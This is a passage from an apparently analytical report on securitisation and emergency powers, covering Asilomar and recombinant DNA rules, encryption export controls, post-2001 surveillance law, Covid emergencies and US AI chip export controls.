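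Cobb regards weapons as one of the most significant subjects that the meeting avoided, and notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make them with recombinant DNA. The organisers had some excuse. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons, came into force a month later, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out. Since the Soviet programme continued in spite of that treaty, a paragraph from Asilomar would hardly have stopped it. But the choice shaped the rules, which dealt with accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. (Congress tightened control of dangerous microbes after the anthrax letters of 2001.)

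The organisers also invited people for their scientific expertise, which left the public out. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. None of the group's members attended, and one later said a lone left-winger among 150 people would have been a "set-up".

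*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how people outside the laboratories often feared instead that recombinant DNA was a step towards redesigning human beings. Berg had encountered this fear at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where students argued until midnight about human engineering while he tried to steer them to health hazards. By confining the question to laboratory safety, the scientists made it one that experiments could answer, but they also decided for everyone else which question mattered.

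### The 1976 guidelines and the Cambridge ordinance

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, and the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. The guidelines are hard to place on the scale of state measures, because they could ruin an academic career without making any experiment illegal. Accounts differ on whether companies had to comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research,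 1975-1981* says federal agencies compelled private laboratories to do so. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, wrote the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, and recalls there that companies submitted proposals voluntarily.

Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that an agency could not both pay for research and police it. The objection was fair, but researchers obeyed the agency because it controlled their funding.

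On the day the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

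The council also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. It unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with some additions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the mayor's amendment for a complete ban failed.

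The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed 9–0 on 7 February, turned the NIH guidelines into local law. It required a city committee to review every proposal and inspect laboratories, banned the most hazardous class of experiments, and subjected violators to a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. This legal power was close to step 3 of the scale, and it has lasted. Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that the committee still exists and that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in the city. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

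### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, mainly to override local rules with temporary federal ones. More ambitious bills soon replaced it, but none of the twelve became law. Some members wanted heavy penalties, others trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others preferred to leave the matter to cities and states.

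The delay gave researchers time to produce evidence. In 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. The NIH also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in that form than on its own. These results were stronger evidence than the absence of accidents, because a few years without an accident reveal little about the risk of rare disasters.

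The NIH eased the guidelines in January 1979, and by about 1982 it had left most remaining oversight to local institutions. By then, some of the Asilomar organisers had proposed making the guidelines voluntary. Walters estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most, and considers that delay reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975.

The scientists named no enemy and asked for precautions that they expected to revise, which fits the logic of risk that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. On the strict reading of the Copenhagen account, gene splicing was never securitised in the United States, although some of the claims in Cambridge came close.

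### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a secret number, can read it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 56-bit key therefore has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

Soldiers, spies and diplomats were long the main users of encryption, and the State Department kept it on the US Munitions List beside tanks and missiles. Nobody could export it without a licence, and the department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but not much stronger products. Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but many companies sold the weak version everywhere because making two versions was expensive.

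The NSA feared losing foreign intelligence, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared losing wiretaps on kidnappers, drug traffickers and terrorists. Unlike the biologists, the agencies stood to lose capabilities of their own, and outsiders could not examine much of their evidence. Bigo's account of security professionals fits both agencies well.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in the form of a chip for secure telephones. The Clipper chip would give callers strong encryption while keeping a spare key for the police, an arrangement known as key escrow. It worked as follows:

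1. Two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for the call, and each chip encrypted the conversation with a secret NSA cipher.
2. The chip also transmitted a short block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the call's key.
3. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's permanent key, which could unlock that copy.
4. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could send the serial number to both agencies, combine the halves, recover the call's key and listen.

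The scheme was voluntary, so it belongs at step 1. The government hoped to create a market by buying the telephones itself and making them easier to export. Few others wanted one, because foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone for which American officials held the key, and criminals could buy something else.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the block of data. The receiving device used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to check that the block was genuine. A user could therefore generate false blocks until one passed, then use the encryption without leaving the police a usable key. The plan faded over the next two years.

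The FBI's alarm did lead to a lasting duty on telephone networks, though not on encryption. In October 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them, but a company did not have to decrypt messages if it had no key.

### The National Research Council's review

Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent study, which became the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Most members of the study committee held security clearances and heard the agencies' classified case. The report nevertheless recommended that the government promote widespread use of encryption, because banks, companies and citizens needed protection too. The committee opposed any law against domestic encryption and wanted export controls relaxed in stages, but not abolished. It also found that the public debate did not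 require secret information, and criticised the government for not fully explaining why it had rejected other policies.

The Defense and Commerce departments had paid for the study, which makes its conclusions harder to dismiss as the work of opponents. Citizens cannot apply Floyd's test for just securitisation to evidence they are not allowed to see. The study partly addressed this problem, because people outside the agencies had seen the evidence and were not persuaded. In the *Progressive* case, by contrast, Judge Warren had declined to appoint an independent panel.

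### Export controls under a standing emergency

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems with a spare key. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a voice in licensing decisions.

Clinton issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as a further step in a national emergency he had declared on 19 August 1994. His *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on the National Emergency* described the threat as one "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979". He had declared the emergency because Congress had let the ordinary export law expire, not because of encryption, a war or a terrorist attack, and he used an emergency law to keep the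 same licensing system running.

This was an awkward fit for a law about foreign threats. Uncontrolled exports might have armed hostile states, but the immediate cause of the emergency was Congress's failure to legislate. Congress briefly revived the statute in late 2000, and Bush ended the 1994 emergency the following spring (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report*). The statute lapsed again that August, and Bush declared the second emergency. It lasted until 2018, when Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act and replaced it with the export law that the government later applied to AI models. The Congressional Research Service (2019) puts the total time under emergency law at nearly 25 years.

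An emergency power had become the ordinary basis for export licensing, and nobody had to persuade an audience that survival was at stake. The arrangement can reasonably be defended, because presidents were preserving rules that Congress had once approved, and exporters would have found sudden deregulation more exceptional than continued licensing. Congress could have ended the emergency or passed a new statute at any time. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019) notes that until recently members of Congress had rarely discussed changing either of the emergency laws involved.

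### Bernstein and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech under the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it let officials block speech in advance without adequate safeguards such as time limits and prompt court review. After the Commerce Department took over the licensing of encryption exports, she ruled against the new rules as well.

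In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one, but in September it withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first.

Regulations issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single government review. Anyone could post freely available encryption source code online after notifying the Commerce Department. Exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, remained forbidden, and companies still had to file some reports. Most of the licensing power had shrunk to a level between steps 2 and 3.

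### What reversed the encryption controls

Industry probably did the most to prevent lasting state control of encryption. By the late 1990s American companies were selling software for online shopping and banking, and could show Congress the orders they were losing. In 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The FBI also had allies in Congress. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee backed a proposal to require that encryption sold in the United States include a way for police to decrypt it, but the proposal never became law.

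Foreign competition made the companies' case against export controls hard to rebut. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so when Washington refused an export licence, the customer often bought elsewhere. Yet officials had known about foreign products for years, and Clinton's 1996 order allowed controls even when equivalent products were available abroad. Foreign products weakened the policy, but companies had to organise to win votes against it.

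The courts gave the government a reason to act soon, although it had won a similar case in Washington in 1996. The White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after the appeals ruling in Bernstein's case. That case explains the generous treatment of source code better than that of commercial products, which were not at issue.

Expert dissent took longer to have an effect. Blaze damaged the Clipper scheme, and the National Research Council made relaxing the controls a respectable position, but the government ignored much of the council's advice for three years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and officials could then hardly claim that a 56-bit limit left customers safe.

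### The five questions for both cases

| Question | Gene splicing | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the threat? | Molecular biologists, at first by inference and later through repeatable tests | The NSA and FBI, partly on secret evidence; independent experts then reviewed it |
| What was under threat? | Laboratory workers, the public, and other species | American intelligence gathering and police investigations |
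| Who had to accept the claim? | Researchers and the NIH did; Cambridge did in part; Congress could not agree | Presidents and licensing officials did; buyers rejected Clipper, and Congress never required spare keys |
| Which power followed? | A voluntary pause, conditions on federal grants, and local licensing | An old export power in a new use, and a voluntary chip |
| What ended it? | New evidence led the NIH to relax its rules; Cambridge still issues permits | Business pressure, foreign products and litigation; light export rules remain |

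## Terrorism in 2001 and Covid-19 in 2020: how emergency powers start and end

Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and Covid-19 killed about 350,000 Americans in 2020 alone. The Central Intelligence Agency had told President George W. Bush in August 2001 that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States, and in January 2019 the director of national intelligence had written that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak of disease. Neither warning led to new powers, but once people were dying, governments gained exceptional ones within weeks. Some have lasted much longer than others.

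### From the attacks to the PATRIOT Act

Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September, which let him call up reservists and lift legal limits on the number of senior officers. Presidents have renewed it every year since.

On 26 October, 45 days after the attacks, Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which the Senate had passed by 98 votes to one. In intelligence cases, investigators could now follow a suspect from one telephone to the next without a new court order for each. They could search a home and tell the owner later, and share more of what they learned with prosecutors. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible things", including business records, with a secret court's approval.

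Congress could move this fast because officials had wanted many of these powers for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, President Clinton asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the law it passed in 1996. Congress had also dropped delayed-notice searches from a bill against methamphetamine. This history fits Bigo's account of security professionals well. But a proposal made before an attack can still be a good response to it. The rules separating intelligence officers from criminal investigators had hampered the search for two of the hijackers.

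Congress set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

### The telephone records, from 2001 to 2020

In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. For more than four years the programme ran without a court order.

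In May 2006 the government moved its bulk collection of phone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The statute required that records be relevant to an authorised investigation, and the government argued that all of them were, because analysts could find unknown terrorists only by searching everybody's call records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's side in secret, agreed and renewed its order about every ninety days. It did not write an opinion explaining this reading of the law until August 2013. Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know how the court interpreted it.

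An analyst started from a "seed" phone number with a suspected link to terrorism and could follow its contacts out to three steps. If every number had been in touch with 50 new ones, a single search would reach 50 numbers at the first step, 2,500 at the second and 125,000 at the third.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave one of the court's orders to journalists in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, then examined the programme with access to classified briefings. The board published its report on 23 January 2014, its chairman told a House committee (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). It concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and found no case in which the records had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

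Two of the five members dissented, according to Free Government Information, a site run by librarians. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that the programme might prove useful only when the country faced another large plot. Her point is fair for rare disasters, but no record of failure could count against a programme defended this way.

The finding did not end the collection. President Obama could have stopped it himself, but a year later the board still listed its main recommendation as not implemented, according to Common Dreams (2015). A court ruling and an expiry date then forced a decision. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never allowed bulk collection, and section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. On 2 June Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and made the NSA ask for those connected to a particular suspect.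 Bulk collection stopped that November.

The NSA shut down the narrower programme in 2019, after companies sent it records it had no right to receive. The board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have. Section 215 in its 2001 form lapsed in March 2020, when Congress could not agree on a renewal.

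The Copenhagen account does not fit this case well. Nobody asked the public to accept bulk collection, because the public did not know about it. The legal audience was a court that heard only one side. The argument over whether the threat justified bulk collection began twelve years after the collection started.

### Section 702 and a warning that failed

Bush's secret programme had also collected the content of some international calls and emails. After newspapers exposed this in 2005, Congress gave it a legal basis, first in 2007 and then in 2008 through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under Section 702, the surveillance court approved general procedures once a year, and the agencies chose foreign targets abroad without a separate order for each. They had nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*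 (2026).

Some foreigners under surveillance write to Americans, and the FBI could search the collected material for an American's messages without a warrant. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that a temporary counterterrorism power had spread to drugs and cybersecurity. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, told Congress it would be a mistake to require a second warrant for material the government had lawfully collected.

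In June 2026 FISA Section 702 came up for renewal, and senior officials made what looks like a textbook securitising move. Defense Secretary Hegseth called a lapse "devastating to our national security", and President Trump linked renewal to safety at the World Cup. But Trump had recently chosen Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support had collapsed. *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), an article hostile to the programme, reports that the House voted the extension down by 218 to 198. The law expired on 12 June. Balzacq would expect this result, because the audience's opinion of the speaker had changed even though the threat was the same.

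Little changed immediately when Section 702 lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations run until they expire, and lawmakers said the court had approved a new one in March. Companies that refused to comply risked fines of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, another former NSA lawyer, told NPR in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk.

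*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 supporters were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met, and that one senator proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. Two Republican committee chairmen had earlier suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Presidents had dealt with the lapsed export law in much the same way.

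### The anthrax letters and the select agent rules

A week after the attacks of September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill.

The United States already had a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, called select agents. Under a 1996 law, laboratories had to register to ship anything on the list, but not to keep anthrax in a freezer. The PATRIOT Act made it a crime to hold select agents without a peaceful purpose, and barred some people from handling them, including felons and citizens of countries that the US government considered sponsors of terrorism. In June 2002 Congress required every laboratory that possessed a select agent to register with the government, and every person with access to pass an FBI check. This licensing system, step 3 on the scale, remains in force.

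The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the 2002 rules were aimed at the wrong people, since Ivins already had official permission to work with anthrax. A decade after those rules, the government added closer checks on the reliability of staff who worked with the most dangerous agents.

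The rules covered deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar organisers had left out. Biologists have complained about the paperwork, but few have argued for ending the registration of anthrax.

### How forecasts became Covid emergencies

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Italy declared a national one the next day, and 99 governments, about half the world's total, had done the same by 10 May.

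The best-known assessment came from Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London on 16 March. They assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at first and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. They estimated that without any response, 81 per cent of the population would be infected. In a country of about 66 million, those infection and death rates would mean roughly 480,000 deaths. The full model, which treated age groups separately, gave 510,000 deaths for Great Britain and 2.2 million for the United States.

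These numbers described what would happen if neither governments nor individuals changed anything, which the researchers thought unlikely. Politicians often left that condition out. The forecast could not be checked afterwards, because people did change their behaviour and Britain locked down a week after the report. The report cannot have prompted the American emergency, because Trump had already declared it on 13 March.

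Trump's declaration mainly released money and relaxed rules for hospitals. Governors issued the orders that closed businesses and kept people at home, under state laws that legislators had mostly written for floods, fires and riots. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, describes an unprecedented increase in lawmaking by governors alone, and suggests that people resisted partly because one official was making nearly all the rules. Judges mostly deferred to officials while little was known about the virus, then became stricter, according to Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?*.

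One federal order had a weaker link to the disease. Starting in March 2020, the government used a 1944 health law to turn migrants back at the border without hearing asylum claims, about 2.8 million times over three years. Scientists at the health agency that issued the order reportedly saw no good medical reason for it. The order fails the second half of Floyd's test for successful securitisation, which requires that the threat be the actual reason for the action.

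### Which Covid measures ended

Almost all the Covid-19 restrictions on daily life ended. American governors lifted their stay-at-home orders, and the Supreme Court blocked a federal ban on evictions in 2021 and a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in 2022. Congress ended the national emergency in April 2023, and the separate public health emergency expired that May, along with the border expulsions. Britain's main temporary law had a two-year limit, and most of its emergency provisions expired in 2022. Legal immunity for makers of Covid vaccines and treatments has lasted longer in the United States, where the government has extended it to the end of 2029.

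On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date and allowed prison terms of up to five years for people over what they reported about Covid, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes. Parliament repealed the law in June but gave the government new powers for medical crises. In 2022, Orbán declared another emergency over the war in Ukraine.

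Several American states went beyond ending the measures and cut back the powers themselves:

- Michigan's governor had relied on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely. In October 2020 the state's Supreme Court struck it down by four votes to three, because the legislature had handed over too much of its own power. Legislators repealed the law in 2021 after a petition campaign.
- Pennsylvania's governor could renew an emergency every ninety days, and legislators needed a two-thirds majority to overcome his veto. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.
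- Kentucky now limits many emergency orders to thirty days without the legislature's consent. Ohio set a limit of ninety days on a declaration and let legislators cancel one earlier.

Wisconsin's highest court also invalidated emergency orders, on grounds similar to those in Michigan, according to *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The Cato Institute, which wants states to set comparable limits before any AI emergency, calls the pandemic reforms reactive and unnecessarily partisan. In Michigan, Pennsylvania and Kentucky, Republican legislatures did face Democratic governors. In Ohio, however, Republicans overrode the veto of a governor from their own party.

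### What the cross-country studies found

About nine in ten constitutions set out how a government may declare an emergency and what it may then do. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) asked whether the wording of these clauses affected what governments did in the pandemic. They scored each constitution on how hard it is to declare an emergency, which depends on who must agree and what grounds are allowed. They also scored how much power the government gains, such as the right to dissolve parliament, censor the press or seize property.

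They followed 158 countries day by day from January to 10 May 2020, which gave 9,665 observations. They then used a regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds that a government would declare an emergency on a given day. Governments that stood to gain more power from an emergency were significantly more likely to declare one. The difficulty of declaring one made no clear difference.

Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant", but their estimates contradict this. A 0.1 rise in the score for what a government gains multiplies the odds by about 2.3. A doubling of recorded infections multiplies them by about 2.1, if the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual. In early 2020, infections doubled every few days in many places.

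A simpler comparison further weakens the result for some countries. Among democracies where leaders have little power to make law by decree, 79 per cent had declared an emergency, whether their constitutions gave them much extra power or little. The rates differed where decree powers are strong, at 60 per cent against 41.

The abstract also states that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curb media freedom, which is a stronger claim than the study's figures support. The researchers counted 132 hostile acts against journalists and the media, but governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to commit them than those that had not. Among autocracies, however, 52 per cent of those whose emergency clauses gave the ruler much extra power had arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those whose clauses gave little.

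The same economists had already studied natural disasters and terrorism. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that natural disasters kill more people where the constitution gives the executive more emergency power, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. An earlier study of terrorism in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions found that more attacks made an emergency more likely and that governments became more repressive once they had declared one. Countries already under an emergency then suffered more attacks. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), a later study of Muslim-majority countries, found that governments declared emergencies more readily where it was politically easy to do so.

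Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied the longer-term effect of emergencies on democracy. They combined records of emergencies in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 with country experts' ratings, which showed 54 episodes in which democracy eroded or broke down. Allowing for factors such as wealth and inequality, they found democracies 59 per cent more likely to erode under an emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75 per cent. Both figures are relative increases. If two democracies in a hundred would otherwise begin to erode in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would make it three and a half, so most emergencies would still end without such a decline.

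### Why the correlation may not show cause

A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, but might have found another way to weaken them without one. Turkey's President Erdoğan declared an emergency after the failed coup of 2016 and used it to jail tens of thousands of people, but his government had already been pressuring judges and journalists for years.

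A third factor, such as a riot, coup or civil war, can also lead a government to declare an emergency and damage democracy directly. The same problem affects the finding about terrorism, since governments declare emergencies where they expect more attacks, and a bombing campaign tends to continue for a while whatever the government does. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this difficulty in the first version of their paper, where they compared emergencies to a fever, a symptom that may also make the patient worse. In addition, the experts who rated the countries usually knew about the emergencies and may have marked a country down for having one.

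The research on constitutions is less vulnerable to some of these problems. Most governments did not write their emergency clauses with Covid in mind, so the pandemic cannot have caused those clauses. But countries that give presidents sweeping powers may differ in other ways, such as having weaker hospitals or a history of military rule, and researchers can adjust only for differences that have been measured.

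Case studies can show how the damage happens better than regressions can. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five stable democracies that later declined and found that leaders used emergency rhetoric and informal powers as well as formal declarations. Because it examined only democracies that declined, the study cannot show how often emergencies end badly.

The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg drew a more hopeful conclusion from over a hundred countries in early 2020, finding that courts, legislatures and regional governments often restrained national leaders. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that dozens of lawsuits also show how often leaders tried to exceed their powers. Both readings fit the evidence, because when a court strikes down an order, a leader has tried to exceed their powers and the court has stopped them.

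### Do crisis powers recede?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government expands in every great crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Agencies and businesses lobby to keep programmes that benefit them, citizens get used to the programmes, and the court rulings that approved them remain as precedents. Governments can also revive powers that have gone unused. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to restrict trade with wartime enemies.

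Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, rejected the idea that emergency powers are easy to expand but hard to withdraw, in a 2003 article and again in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They objected that its supporters had not explained why this would happen when voters and legislators are free to repeal powers they no longer want. People would also be slower to grant emergency powers if everyone knew they would last. As counterexamples, they pointed to Lincoln's detentions without trial and the internment of Japanese Americans, both of which ended. They also argued that a power may outlast a crisis because it is a good one that the government turned out to lack.

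Covid-19 is evidence against Higgs's ratchet theory, at least in the United States. Nearly all the restrictions ended, and governors in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Ohio now have less emergency power than they had in 2019. Higgs could answer that Michigan's 1945 law supports his point about dormant powers, because legislators passed it after a riot in Detroit and a governor used it against a virus 75 years later. But the law is no longer in force, and his theory predicts that it would have stayed.

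The 2001 powers fit his account better. Congress made most of the expiring PATRIOT Act provisions permanent, and the national emergency and the select agent rules are still in force. The select agent rules also best illustrate Posner and Vermeule's last objection, since a register of laboratories that hold anthrax seems worth having even when there is no emergency. The telephone programme ended completely, but only after nearly two decades.

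The contrast suggests the explanation Posner and Vermeule found missing. When lockdowns closed people's shops, churches and schools, they knew about it and could vote or sue. People whose calls were in an NSA database did not know, so they had no reason to complain, while the agency had good reason to keep the database. Proton, an encrypted email company, adds that parties tend to object to surveillance in opposition and defend it in office.

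Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that all emergency legislation lapse after a strict time limit unless parliament passes it again in the normal way. The American record supports this only in part. An expiry date forced the decision on telephone records in 2015 and ended Section 702 in 2026, but in 2006 Congress responded to one by making powers permanent. The effect of an expiry date depends largely on who has to approve the renewal. Section 702 needed a House majority, which it lacked, while the emergency declared in September 2001 needs only the president's signature each year.

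## Competition with China: chip licences, customer checks and proposals for surveillance

The Commerce Department wrote the American controls on AI chips under the export law of 2018, so they needed no declared emergency and have no expiry date. Officials justified them by the danger that China would use AI to overtake the United States, not by a danger from AI to humanity. The controls began in 2022 with chip sales, and by the end of 2026 exporters also had to find out who was renting computing time in data centres abroad.

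### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Leaders of congressional committees nominated most of the fifteen members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce nominated the rest, according to the NSCAI membership list. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice-chair. The members also included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

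The commission published its final report in March 2021. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to lead the world within a decade. They added that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

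Schmidt and Work admitted that much about AI remained unknown, but cited Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. The remark is reasonable in general, but it can justify acting on almost any forecast, because by its logic waiting for better evidence always reduces the freedom to act. The commission had received more than 200 briefings by November 2019, some of them classified, so outsiders could check only part of the evidence.

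The commission mostly asked for money, including $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. Several members ran companies that could expect to sell computing power to the government. Bigo would have predicted that people who sell AI would recommend buying more of it, though their financial interest doesn't make the assessment wrong.

Export controls were a smaller part of the plan. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reported that the commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for the machines China needed to make advanced chips. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) included the principle that controls should not replace investment and innovation.

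The commissioners then tried to persuade people with legal authority. Four of them presented the findings to two House subcommittees on 12 March (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, *Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). The commission planned to spend six months getting its proposals into the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, joined the White House staff that spring to work on technology and national security. The assessment could have reached the officials who designed the chip controls through him, but his move does not prove that the commission caused the controls.

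### The chip rules of October 2022

In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent "is informed" letters to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its competitor AMD. The letters required export licences for the companies' best chips before any public rule existed. On 7 October the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the requirement to the whole industry. It covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and computers containing them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It also covered many chips made abroad with American technology. Officials would reject applications for China by default.

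Allen (2023), who studied how allied governments saw the rule, called it a reversal of nearly three decades of American policy. Earlier controls had mostly depended on who the buyer was and how they would use the product, so a Chinese university could often buy products that a Chinese missile laboratory was barred from buying. The new rule restricted exports of the most powerful chips to the entire country.

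The rule also went further than the commission, which had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Three weeks before the rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. A policy with that aim has no natural stopping point, since any Chinese progress is a reason for tighter controls.

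The first version of the rule covered only chips that both computed fast and exchanged data with other chips fast, so Nvidia designed the A800, which computed as fast as a banned chip but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

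The chip rule passes Floyd's test for a successful securitisation because officials acted and cited a threat to justify the action. It belongs at step 3 of the scale. It is harder to say whether the rule was exceptional. The government had licensed exports for decades, and the rule relied on a permanent law. But officials applied that law to a large commercial market, and the main provisions took effect within two weeks, before the public could comment.

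### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

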